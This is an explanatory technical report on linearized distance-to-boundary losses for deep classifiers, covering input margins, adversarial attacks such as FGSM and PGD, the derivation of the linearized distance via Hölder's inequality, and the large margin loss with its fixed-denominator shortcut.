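# Linearized distance-to-boundary losses for deep classifiers

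## Classifiers, margins and adversarial perturbations

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed set of classes. The input margin of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest change that would bring another class's score level with the correct class's score. A network with large input margins keeps its answer when noise or an adversary alters an image slightly, so several research groups have tried to train for large margins directly. Nobody can compute the margin exactly for a large network, so a family of training losses, called linearized distance-to-boundary losses, estimates it by dividing the difference between two class scores by the norm of that difference's gradient. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the large margin loss, the member of this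 family that this report covers most.

### Scores, losses and gradients

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit of that class. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, 2020). Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit. For example, if a network gives an image the logits 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the prediction is cat.

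Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they assign to the true class. For the image above, the loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can always lower it further by widening the gap between the true logit and the rest. The hinge loss equals max(0, γ − gap) for some target γ, so it is zero once the gap reaches γ, and the example then stops contributing to training.

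Training lowers the loss by following its gradient with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, while the images stay fixed. It is also possible to hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss, or a logit, with respect to the input. This input gradient has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss or logit changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding gradients in a network, computes either gradient efficiently. Attacks and linearized distances both depend on the input gradient.

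### Measuring a change to an image

The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, so a limit on it allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, so a limit on it applies to each pixel separately. For an image with only two pixels, the points within a fixed distance of it form a diamond in l1, a disc in l2 and a square in l-infinity.

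Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives an l1 size of 10, an l2 size of 1 and an l-infinity size of 0.1. Changing one pixel by 1 gives a size of 1 in all three. The two changes are equally large in l2, but the first is ten times as large as the second in l1 and a tenth as large in l-infinity.

A small l-infinity change to the input can have a large effect on a classifier's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear score with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96m.

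### The decision boundary and two kinds of margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. The logit gap g(x) is the true class's logit minus another class's logit at input x. It is positive when the true class has the higher logit, zero on the boundary between the two classes and negative beyond it. With more than two classes, there is a gap for each other class, and the prediction is correct when the smallest gap is positive. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) call this smallest gap the logit margin in *Does simple trump complex?*, while other authors call it the output margin.

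The input margin is the distance, in a chosen norm, from x to the nearest point of the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues stress that it has little in common with the output margin beyond the name. Computing the output margin takes one run of the network. Only the input margin provides a practical guarantee, because no perturbation smaller than this margin can change the prediction at x.

Multiplying all the logits in the example by ten, to 40, 10 and 0, raises the gap between cat and dog from 3 to 30 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.07 to less than a trillionth. Every tie remains a tie, so the boundary does not move and every input margin stays the same. A network can therefore do well on a loss that depends only on the logits without becoming more robust to adversarial perturbations. Dividing the gap by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input removes this dependence on scale,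 because the gradient also grows tenfold.

### Why the exact distance is out of reach

For a linear classifier, the gap has the form g(x) = w·x + b, and the boundary between two classes is a hyperplane. The maximum rate at which the gap falls is the same at every point, so the exact distance to the boundary is the gap divided by that rate. If the gap is 10 and falls by at most 5 per unit of movement, the boundary is 2 units away.

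Most deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The whole network is linear across any region of inputs where no unit switches between these two states. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the linear calculation is exact if the boundary it finds is no farther away than the edge of the current region. Otherwise the boundary might lie in any of the neighbouring regions. There can be a great many of these, each with its own slope. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that a solver that enumerates the cases for n ReLUs may face 2^n of them, and proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every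 case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the result to the question of whether any input within distance ε of x receives a different class. Their proof builds a ReLU network that evaluates a logical formula, so finding a perturbation that changes the class amounts to solving the formula. Approximating the answer can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for l1 distances can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the correct one, where n is the number of neurons.

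These are worst-case theorems about networks constructed to be hard, and Marro and Lombardi say they did not study how often such networks arise in practice. But exact solvers have been slow in practice too. Weng and colleagues report that verifying a single data point on a network with 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours. Search algorithms are much faster, but they give only an upper bound. If a search finds a class change at distance 0.2, the boundary is at most 0.2 away and may be nearer. The bound can be tight on small networks. Marro and Lombardi pooled seven search algorithms on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the best result overestimated the exact distance by 2 to 5 percent on average.

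### Adversarial perturbations and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to change a model's prediction. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the prediction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe networks that tolerate a lot of noise even though, for virtually any image, the decision boundary is very close in some direction. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such directions. Some attacks seek the minimal adversarial perturbation, which is the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Others seek the perturbation that increases the loss most without exceeding a fixed size ε. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

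In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the adversary sees only the network's outputs, or builds the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers to the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It takes one step,

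x + ε · sign(∇_x L),

where L is the loss, and so moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient at x. The iterative version, IFGSM, appeared in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) under the name "basic iterative method". It repeats the step at a smaller size, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same recipe, usually from a random starting point within the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test.

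Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. One CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At a fixed ε, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Its accuracy was 64.2% under a black-box attack, in which the seven-step perturbations came from a separately trained copy of the network.

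A worse problem is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks, so the model seems more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Using attacks adapted to each defense, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs, such as one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones and black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases of masking and is not a conclusive test.

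Large logits alone can cause masking. When the true class's probability is close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found PGD ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients vanished in almost every coordinate. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, was enough to make the assessment much more accurate. Any training method that widens logit gaps could have this side effect, so a strong result against only cross-entropy attacks deserves some suspicion.

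Adversarial training is the main established defense. At each training step, an attack perturbs the images to raise the loss, and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD, and they trained on PGD examples instead. The extra attack steps take a lot of computation, up to fifty times that of standard training in some cases, according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. This helps explain the appeal of a loss that needs only one or two gradients.

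Croce and Hein responded to unreliable testing with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximizes the cross-entropy.
- Targeted APGD, which pushes the image toward each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation.
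- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Brooks and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for evaluating robustness.

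### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation sizes

Most experiments on margin losses use two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey-scale at 28 by 28 pixels. Elsayed and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the training images to choose settings and trained on the other 55,000. The task is easy, and their ordinary cross-entropy model reached 99.4% on the test images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Brooks and colleagues split the training images into sets of 45,000 and 5,000. A good undefended network gets about 95% right.

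Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the usual l-infinity limit on MNIST is 0.3. That would be very large for a photograph, but Goodfellow and colleagues justify sizes of this order by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues observe that the test is meaningless above 0.5, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

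On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which papers also write as 8 or rounded to 0.031. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps. The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, so one that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an l2 size of about 1.7.

### From support vector machines to the input space

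Training for a large margin is older than deep learning. The support vector machine, whose standard form dates from the 1990s, separates two classes with the plane that lies farthest from the nearest training points. The classifier is linear in features that the designer picks beforehand, so the margin has an exact formula.

Deep networks learn their features, so the formula no longer applies. Early work on their margins stayed at the output layer, where the logit gap is easy to compute. *On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2015) counts the share of training examples whose output margin is at or below a threshold and bounds the expected error by that share plus a measure of the network's flexibility. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the same researchers held that cross-entropy does not maximize margins and added terms to it that do so at the output. However, Soudry and co-authors proved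 in 2017 that gradient descent on cross-entropy does reach the largest-margin solution, though only for linear models.

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers turned to margins measured at the input. Elsayed and colleagues credit Huang and co-authors with deriving the linearized distance in 2015 for adversarial training under different norms. In 2016, Sokolić and co-authors proposed a penalty on the network's derivatives that enlarges margins in l2 only. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko, and separately Matyasko and Chau, used similar linearizations to train against adversarial perturbations. Matyasko and Chau did so on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used the same distance estimate in a loss that can be applied in any l_p norm with p ≥ 1 and at any layer. They tested it with wrong labels and small training sets as well as against attacks.

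## Estimating distance to the boundary from one gradient

The linearized distance is how far an input x would have to move for the logit gap to reach zero if the gap kept falling at the fastest rate possible at x. Computing it for one rival class requires only the gap and one backpropagation pass to get its gradient.

### From the exact problem to the formula

Suppose a network classifies x correctly, so g(x) is positive for some rival class. The exact distance from x to the boundary with that class is the smallest value in the problem

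minimize ‖δ‖_p subject to g(x + δ) = 0,

where δ is the change to the image and p is 1, 2 or ∞, depending on the norm. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, start from the same definition.

For a deep network the constraint makes this problem intractable, so the first step is to replace g near x by its first-order Taylor approximation,

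g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

Here ∇g(x) is the gradient of the gap with respect to the input, and the dot denotes the dot product. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the constraint ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). The changes δ that satisfy it form a hyperplane, and the remaining task is to find the shortest such δ.

Hölder's inequality gives the length of the shortest change. For any vectors u and v, it states that

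|u·v| ≤ ‖u‖_q ‖v‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Take u = ∇g(x) and v = δ. The constraint fixes the left-hand side at g(x), so g(x) ≤ ‖∇g(x)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. Dividing by the gradient's norm gives

‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

In the linear approximation, no shorter change can close the gap. Some change of exactly this length always does close it, so the bound is the minimum:

linearized distance = |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

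The absolute value makes the formula work on both sides of the boundary.

The q-norm in the denominator is the dual norm of the p-norm. It is l2 for distances in l2, l1 for distances in l-infinity and l-infinity for distances in l1. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) defines the dual norm of u as the largest value of u·v over all v of size at most 1. For a gradient, this is the fastest rate at which the linear approximation can fall per unit of movement, which depends on how movement is measured. One unit of l-infinity movement lets every pixel change by 1 at once, so the absolute slopes of all the pixels add up. One unit of l1 movement is shared among the pixels, so the approximation falls fastest when all of the movement goes to the pixel with the steepest slope.

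### The change that reaches the boundary

In l2, the shortest change points straight down the gradient:

δ = −g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂².

Its dot product with the gradient is −g(x), as the constraint requires, and its length is g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂. In l-infinity, every pixel moves by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the gap:

δ = −g(x) sign(∇g(x)) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁.

The dot product of a vector with its own signs is the sum of its absolute values, so the gap again falls by exactly g(x). The step has the same form as in the fast gradient sign method, but that attack uses the gradient of the loss and a preset step size. In l1, the step changes only the pixel with the steepest slope.

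*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives one rule for the norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each pixel moves in proportion to the absolute value of its slope raised to the power q − 1. At q = 2 (the ℓ2 norm) the step follows the gradient, and at q = 1 (the ℓ∞ norm) all pixels move by the same amount.

For example, suppose an input has two numbers, a and b, and the gap is g = 3a + 4b − 5. At the point (3, 4), the gap is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere.

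| Norm for the distance | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | Shortest change | Point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) | (0.14, 1.14) |
| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

The value of g is zero at all three boundary points, up to rounding. With only two inputs, the distances are similar. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the l-infinity distance would be about 1/55 of the l2 distance if g had the same slope in every input.

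The formula puts no limit on pixel values, so the change it finds may require a negative one. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, add the condition that every pixel stays between 0 and 1, and they show that the linearized problem is still quick to solve. In l2, each pixel moves in proportion to its slope until it reaches 0 or 1, and the other pixels move further to compensate. For the gap 3a + 4b − 1 at the point (0.1, 0.9), the plain formula gives a distance of 2.9/5 = 0.58, but the matching change would take a below zero. With a stopped at 0, b has to fall to 0.25, and the distance rises to 0.66. The limits never shorten the distance, and in some cases no permitted image brings the linearized gap to zero.

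### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

When g is linear, the Taylor approximation is an equality, so the formula gives the exact distance. For a deep network, the formula gives an estimate, which can be too large or too small because the gradient changes between x and the boundary.

The support vector machine is the linear case in l2. It separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, so a point lies at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The margin is the smallest such distance over the training points. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the boundary, so we can fix the scale by requiring |w·x + b| = 1 at the nearest training point. The margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and training can maximize it by minimizing ‖w‖₂.

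If (3, 4) were the nearest training point in the example above, we would fix the scale by dividing the weights and the constant by 20. The weights would become (0.15, 0.2), with norm 0.25, and the margin would be 1/0.25 = 4, the same l2 distance as before. A linear classifier uses the same weight norm for every data point, but in a deep network the gradient, and so the denominator, depends on the image, so no single set of weights can be used as w.

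### Several rival classes and wrong predictions

Each rival class has its own linearized distance, and the smallest of these is the estimate of the input margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that if all the scores are linear, the inputs assigned to a given class form a convex polyhedron. The input margin is then the distance to the nearest face of that polyhedron.

A change that brings class j level with the true class doesn't guarantee that j has the top score, because a third class may score higher than both. Huang and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest distance over all rivals avoids this problem. If a third class had overtaken the true class on the way, the boundary with that class would have been closer.

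The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. The cat image with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog has gaps of 3 to dog and 4 to frog. If the gradient norms of these gaps are 1 and 4, the estimated distance is 3 to the boundary with dog and only 1 to the boundary with frog. The estimate uses the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can be small even when each logit changes steeply, provided they rise and fall together.

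Checking every rival class takes a lot of computation. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) computes one gradient per class for each image. *Learning with Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the work by Huang and co-authors, lists this computation as a drawback. On MNIST, the perturbations found by comparing all classes lowered accuracy only slightly more than those from a single gradient of the loss. Jiang and colleagues use only the rival with the highest logit. For the cat image above, that shortcut would give 3, while the minimum over all rivals is 1.

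Some authors measure the distance from the true class and others from the predicted class, and the results differ when the network is wrong. Jiang and colleagues use the true class and keep the sign of the gap, so the estimate is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. In the two-number example, the gap at (0, 0) is −5, and the signed l2 distance is −1. Etmann and colleagues use the predicted class, as does DeepFool. This estimate needs no label and is never negative, but it can be large for a confidently misclassified image because it reflects only how stable the prediction is. A training loss meant to correct mistakes needs the signed version.

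### Rescaled logits and flat regions

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the linearized distance unchanged. Adding the same function of the input to every logit also has no effect, since it cancels in the difference between any two logits.

The invariance holds for logits but not for softmax probabilities, although both have the same decision boundary. Huang and colleagues applied their formula to the softmax outputs. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(g/2), and its gradient is ∇g / (2 cosh²(g/2)). Dividing one by the norm of the other gives

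sinh(g) / ‖∇g‖_q

in place of g / ‖∇g‖_q. Near the boundary the two agree, and at a gap of 1 the version with probabilities is 18% larger. At a gap of 20, as in the two-number example, it gives an l2 distance of about 49 million instead of 4. Huang and colleagues avoided this in training because they kept only the direction of the perturbation and set its length themselves. A loss that uses the distance itself has to work with logits.

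The formula also fails when the gradient is close to zero, because the estimate becomes huge regardless of where the boundary is. For example, a network with a single input t might have the gap g(t) = 1 − max(0, 10t − 1). At t = 0 the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, but the boundary is at t = 0.2. At t = 0.11 the ReLU is on, and the estimate of 0.9/10 = 0.09 is exact.

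Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Such a classifier would have tiny gradients at most data points, so the linearized distance there would carry almost no information about the true distance. Their own bound uses the largest gradient norm in a neighbourhood of x instead of the gradient at x alone, which lets them prove a robustness radius.

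### ReLU networks without biases

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. If a ReLU network has no biases, then multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies every logit by a. Each layer's weights scale their input in this way, and so does the ReLU, because max(0, az) = a max(0, z). The gap therefore satisfies

g(ax) = a g(x) for every a > 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to a and then setting a = 1 gives

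∇g(x)·x = g(x).

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Etmann and colleagues apply it to the linearized distance in l2. Substituting ∇g(x)·x for the gap in the numerator gives

|∇g(x)·x| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient, both treated as long lists of numbers. The estimate depends only on the size of the image and on how well the gradient lines up with it. It cannot exceed ‖x‖₂. By Hölder's inequality, the same limit holds in the other norms, so in l-infinity the estimate is at most the value of the brightest pixel.

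The true margin is also at most ‖x‖₂ in a bias-free network, because an all-black image makes every logit zero, which ties all the classes, and that image is at distance ‖x‖₂ from x. In practice this limit is large. A grey CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 28, while changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by 1.7. For this image, an estimate of 1.7 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.06.

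Most networks do have biases, and these add a second term. Etmann and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's logit equals the dot product of the input with the input gradient, plus the dot product of the biases with the gradient with respect to the biases. The bias term stays constant as long as no ReLU switches on or off. If β is the difference between the bias terms of the two classes, then

g(x) = ∇g(x)·x + β,

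and the l2 estimate is at most ‖x‖₂ |cos θ| + |β| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂. In the two-number example, the point (3, 4) lies exactly along the gradient and has norm 5. Without the constant −5 the distance would be 5, and the constant reduces it by 5/5 = 1, to 4.

The bias-free formula is a fair approximation for some trained networks and a poor one for others, even when they share an architecture and a training method. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 small MNIST networks and fine-tuned a 50-layer network on ImageNet. In both cases they penalized the squared norm of the loss's input gradient and varied the penalty's strength to get models of different robustness. In their least robust ImageNet models, the median size of ∇g(x)·x was about 40% of the median size of the gap, and in the most robust it was almost 100%. In the MNIST models, the ratio instead fell as robustness increased. It was close to 1 until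 the median linearized distance reached about 2.4, and then it dropped quickly below one half.

Etmann and colleagues wanted to explain why robust networks tend to have input gradients that look like the image. If the estimate is close to ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|, then a larger distance requires a gradient that lines up better with the image. On MNIST, the linearized distance of individual images correlated strongly with this alignment. On ImageNet, models with a higher median distance also had a higher median alignment, but the two showed no visible correlation across images within a single model.

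### Where the formula came from

The formula appeared in two 2015 papers, which both used it to find perturbations. The first version of the paper by Huang and co-authors, dated 10 November, already includes the dual norm and the minimum over rival classes. They wanted strong perturbations for training, so that the network would learn from nearly the worst case within a fixed distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to measure how robust existing networks were. A single linear step often misses the boundary of a deep network, so their method, DeepFool, recomputes the gradient and steps again until the class changes. They describe the two-class version as a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero, so the linearized l2 distance is the length of the first Newton step.

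The two groups that trained with similar linearizations in 2017 had different aims. *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning* (Matyasko and Chau, 2017) proposed an objective that maximizes a network's geometric margin, and presented it as an extension of the support vector machine's objective to deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko wanted guarantees, so they applied Hölder's inequality along the whole path from x to x + δ and designed a penalty on the gradients of logit differences to make the resulting bounds larger.

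Two similar derivations appeared in 2018, one behind the large margin loss and the other by Jakubovitz and Giryes. Etmann and colleagues describe both as independent, although Elsayed and colleagues credit Huang and co-authors.

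## Turning the estimate into a training loss

The linearized distance depends on both the image and the network's weights, so training can change the weights to increase it. Elsayed and colleagues set a target distance γ and penalize each training image whose estimated distance is less than γ.

### The penalty for one rival class

Let g_i be the true class's logit minus the logit of rival class i. The signed linearized distance to the boundary between the two classes is

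d_i = g_i / (‖∇g_i‖_q + ε),

where the gradient is with respect to the input and ε is a small constant, 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. The distance is negative when the rival has the higher logit. The penalty is a hinge on this distance:

max(0, γ − d_i).

An image on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of γ minus its distance from the boundary, or zero if that distance is at least γ. An image on the wrong side has a loss of γ plus its distance, because it would have to move that far to be γ past the boundary on the correct side.

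Take the two-number example again, with the gap g = 3a + 4b − 5, l2 distances and a target of γ = 5:

| Point | Gap | Gradient norm | Signed distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), correctly classified | 20 | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| (0, 0), misclassified | −5 | 5 | −1 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

The misclassified point has six times the penalty, but the hinge has the same slope at both points. Increasing either signed distance by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1.

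### Combining the classes and stabilizing the loss

With more than two classes, there is one penalty per rival. Elsayed and colleagues combine them by taking either the largest or the sum, depending on the experiment. Suppose the cat image has an estimated distance of 3 to the boundary with dog and 1 to the boundary with frog. At γ = 5 the penalties are 2 and 4, so the loss is 4 with the maximum and 6 with the sum. The maximum depends only on the nearest boundary, so moving the boundary with dog farther from the image lowers only the sum.

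The large margin loss for an image x is therefore

L_margin(x) = max over i of max(0, γ − g_i / (‖∇g_i‖_q + ε)),

or the same expression with a sum over i in place of the outer maximum. Elsayed and colleagues add a cross-entropy term, whose weight varies between experiments. Brooks and colleagues write the combination as

L = L_CE + λ · L_margin,

where λ sets the strength of the margin term.

Elsayed and colleagues also clip large losses at a threshold, because a small gradient norm in the denominator can make the estimate very large. If a misclassified image has a gap of −1 and a gradient norm of 0.001, its estimated signed distance is about −1,000, and that image could dominate the loss of a batch in which the other distances are around 4.

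If the clip applies to each image separately, an image above the threshold contributes a constant to the margin term. The constant has zero derivative, so that image's gradient comes only from cross-entropy. This affects the images that the network misclassifies by the largest estimated distance, which may include mislabeled images.

The constant ε affects only images with very small gradients. If the gap is 1 and the gradient is zero, the estimate is a million instead of infinity. This is still above any sensible target, so the loss is zero even if the boundary is close, and clipping doesn't help.

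### The support vector machine as a special case

A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference noted that their definition of the margin includes that of the support vector machine. The connection also shows what the deep version lacks. For a linear classifier with two classes and distances in l2, the gradient norm is ‖w‖ at every point. Leaving out ε, the penalty is

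max(0, γ − g/‖w‖) = γ · max(0, 1 − g/(γ‖w‖)).

For a linear classifier, we can choose the scale of the weights freely, as Elsayed and colleagues discuss in an appendix. If we set ‖w‖ = 1/γ, the penalty becomes γ · max(0, 1 − g), which is the standard hinge loss of the support vector machine multiplied by γ.

In a deep network the gradient norm differs from image to image, so no single choice of scale turns every penalty into a hinge on the logit gap. The linearized distance still doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits. If training followed its exact gradient, the margin term would not push the network to rescale its logits, for example from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10.

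### A loss that contains a gradient

Training changes the weights, so it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to them. The numerator of the linearized distance causes no difficulty, because it is a difference of two logits. The denominator is the norm of a gradient with respect to the input, so its derivative with respect to the weights involves mixed second derivatives,

∂²g / ∂x ∂w.

The mixed second derivatives of the gap measure how its slope with respect to each pixel value changes when a weight changes. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with a million weights, there are about three billion of them.

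A program can differentiate the norm of the input gradient without storing the whole table. It computes the input gradient by backpropagation, takes its norm, and then backpropagates through both steps, which takes extra time and memory. Brooks and colleagues describe this computation as too demanding, but Etmann and co-authors did something similar when they penalized the squared input gradient of the loss in a 50-layer ImageNet network, so it is feasible even for fairly large models.

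The second reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked whether the second derivatives exist. For a ReLU network, the mixed derivatives with respect to inputs and weights exist at almost every input. For example, when a unit with output v · max(0, wx) is on, its slope with respect to x is vw, and the derivative of that slope with respect to w is v. The mixed derivative is undefined only where the unit switches on or off.

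The mixed derivatives are computed before the weight update, so they miss any jump in the slope that occurs when the update switches a ReLU on or off. Biases, for example, affect the input gradient of a plain ReLU network only by switching units on or off, so the denominator contributes nothing to their gradient almost everywhere.

### The fixed denominator and the cost of training

Elsayed and colleagues avoid the second derivatives by treating the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. They recompute it on every forward pass, so the loss is correct although its derivative is incomplete. They report that using the full derivative on MNIST made little difference to accuracy but needed much more GPU memory.

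This is a weak test of the shortcut. An ordinary cross-entropy model already reached 99.4% on MNIST, which left little room for either version to do better. Two networks can also have the same accuracy and very different input margins. Comparing the two versions' input margins, or their accuracy under attack, would have been a better test of whether the shortcut is harmless.

With the shortcut, training took 20 to 60% more wall-clock time than with cross-entropy. A rough count of operations gives a similar figure. If a backward pass for all the weights takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, an ordinary training step takes as much as three forward passes. The extra gradient with respect to the input adds about one more, which is a third of the original step. The network is no slower after training, because classifying an image doesn't require the distance.

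The amount of computation grows with the number of rival classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 boundaries to check. Elsayed and colleagues used only one rival class per image there. The second reviewer doubted that this was reasonable and pointed out that the full method therefore did not apply to ImageNet. Brooks and colleagues used only the rival with the highest logit even on CIFAR-10, to save computation.

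Under that rule, the cat image would get no penalty at γ = 2, even though the estimated distance to the boundary with frog is only 1. The rule works better when the gradient norms of the gaps are similar, because the rival class with the highest logit is then likely to have the nearest boundary.

### What the fixed denominator leaves out

The effect of the shortcut follows from the quotient rule. Let D be the gradient norm ‖∇g‖_q, and consider an image whose distance is below the target. Ignoring ε, its penalty is γ − g/D, and the derivative with respect to the weights is

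−∇_w g / D + g ∇_w D / D².

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which has two terms. The first term makes training raise the logit gap. For a correctly classified image, the second makes training lower the norm of the gap's gradient with respect to the input, so the gap falls more slowly on the way to the boundary. Treating the denominator as a constant when differentiating keeps the first term and drops the second.

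The same update would come from a simpler loss,

(1/D) · max(0, γD − g),

with D again held constant. This is a hinge on the logit gap, with a target of γD and a weight of 1/D. At γ = 5, an image with a gradient norm of 5 needs a gap of 25 and has a weight of 0.2, while an image with a gradient norm of 1 needs a gap of 5 and has a weight of 1. An image with a steeper slope has to reach a larger gap, but until it does, each step puts less weight on raising that gap. Nothing in the update directly reduces the slope.

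A small model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an input has a single number t, and the network computes two features from it, t and 10t − 9. The gap is

g = αt + β(10t − 9),

and training can change only α and β. At t = 1 both features equal 1, but the second changes ten times as fast as the first. If α = β = 1, then the gap is 2, the slope is 11 and the boundary is 2/11 ≈ 0.18 away.

With the denominator fixed, α and β have the same effect on the loss, because increasing either by the same amount raises the gap equally. An update starting from α = β therefore keeps them equal. At α = β = 10, the gap is 20 and the slope is 110, so the distance is still 0.18, and training could continue indefinitely without moving the boundary.

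The exact gradient also accounts for the slope. It increases α and reduces β by the same amount, shifting the classifier toward the flatter feature. At α = 1.1 and β = 0.9, the gap is still 2, but the slope is 10.1 and the distance grows to 0.198.

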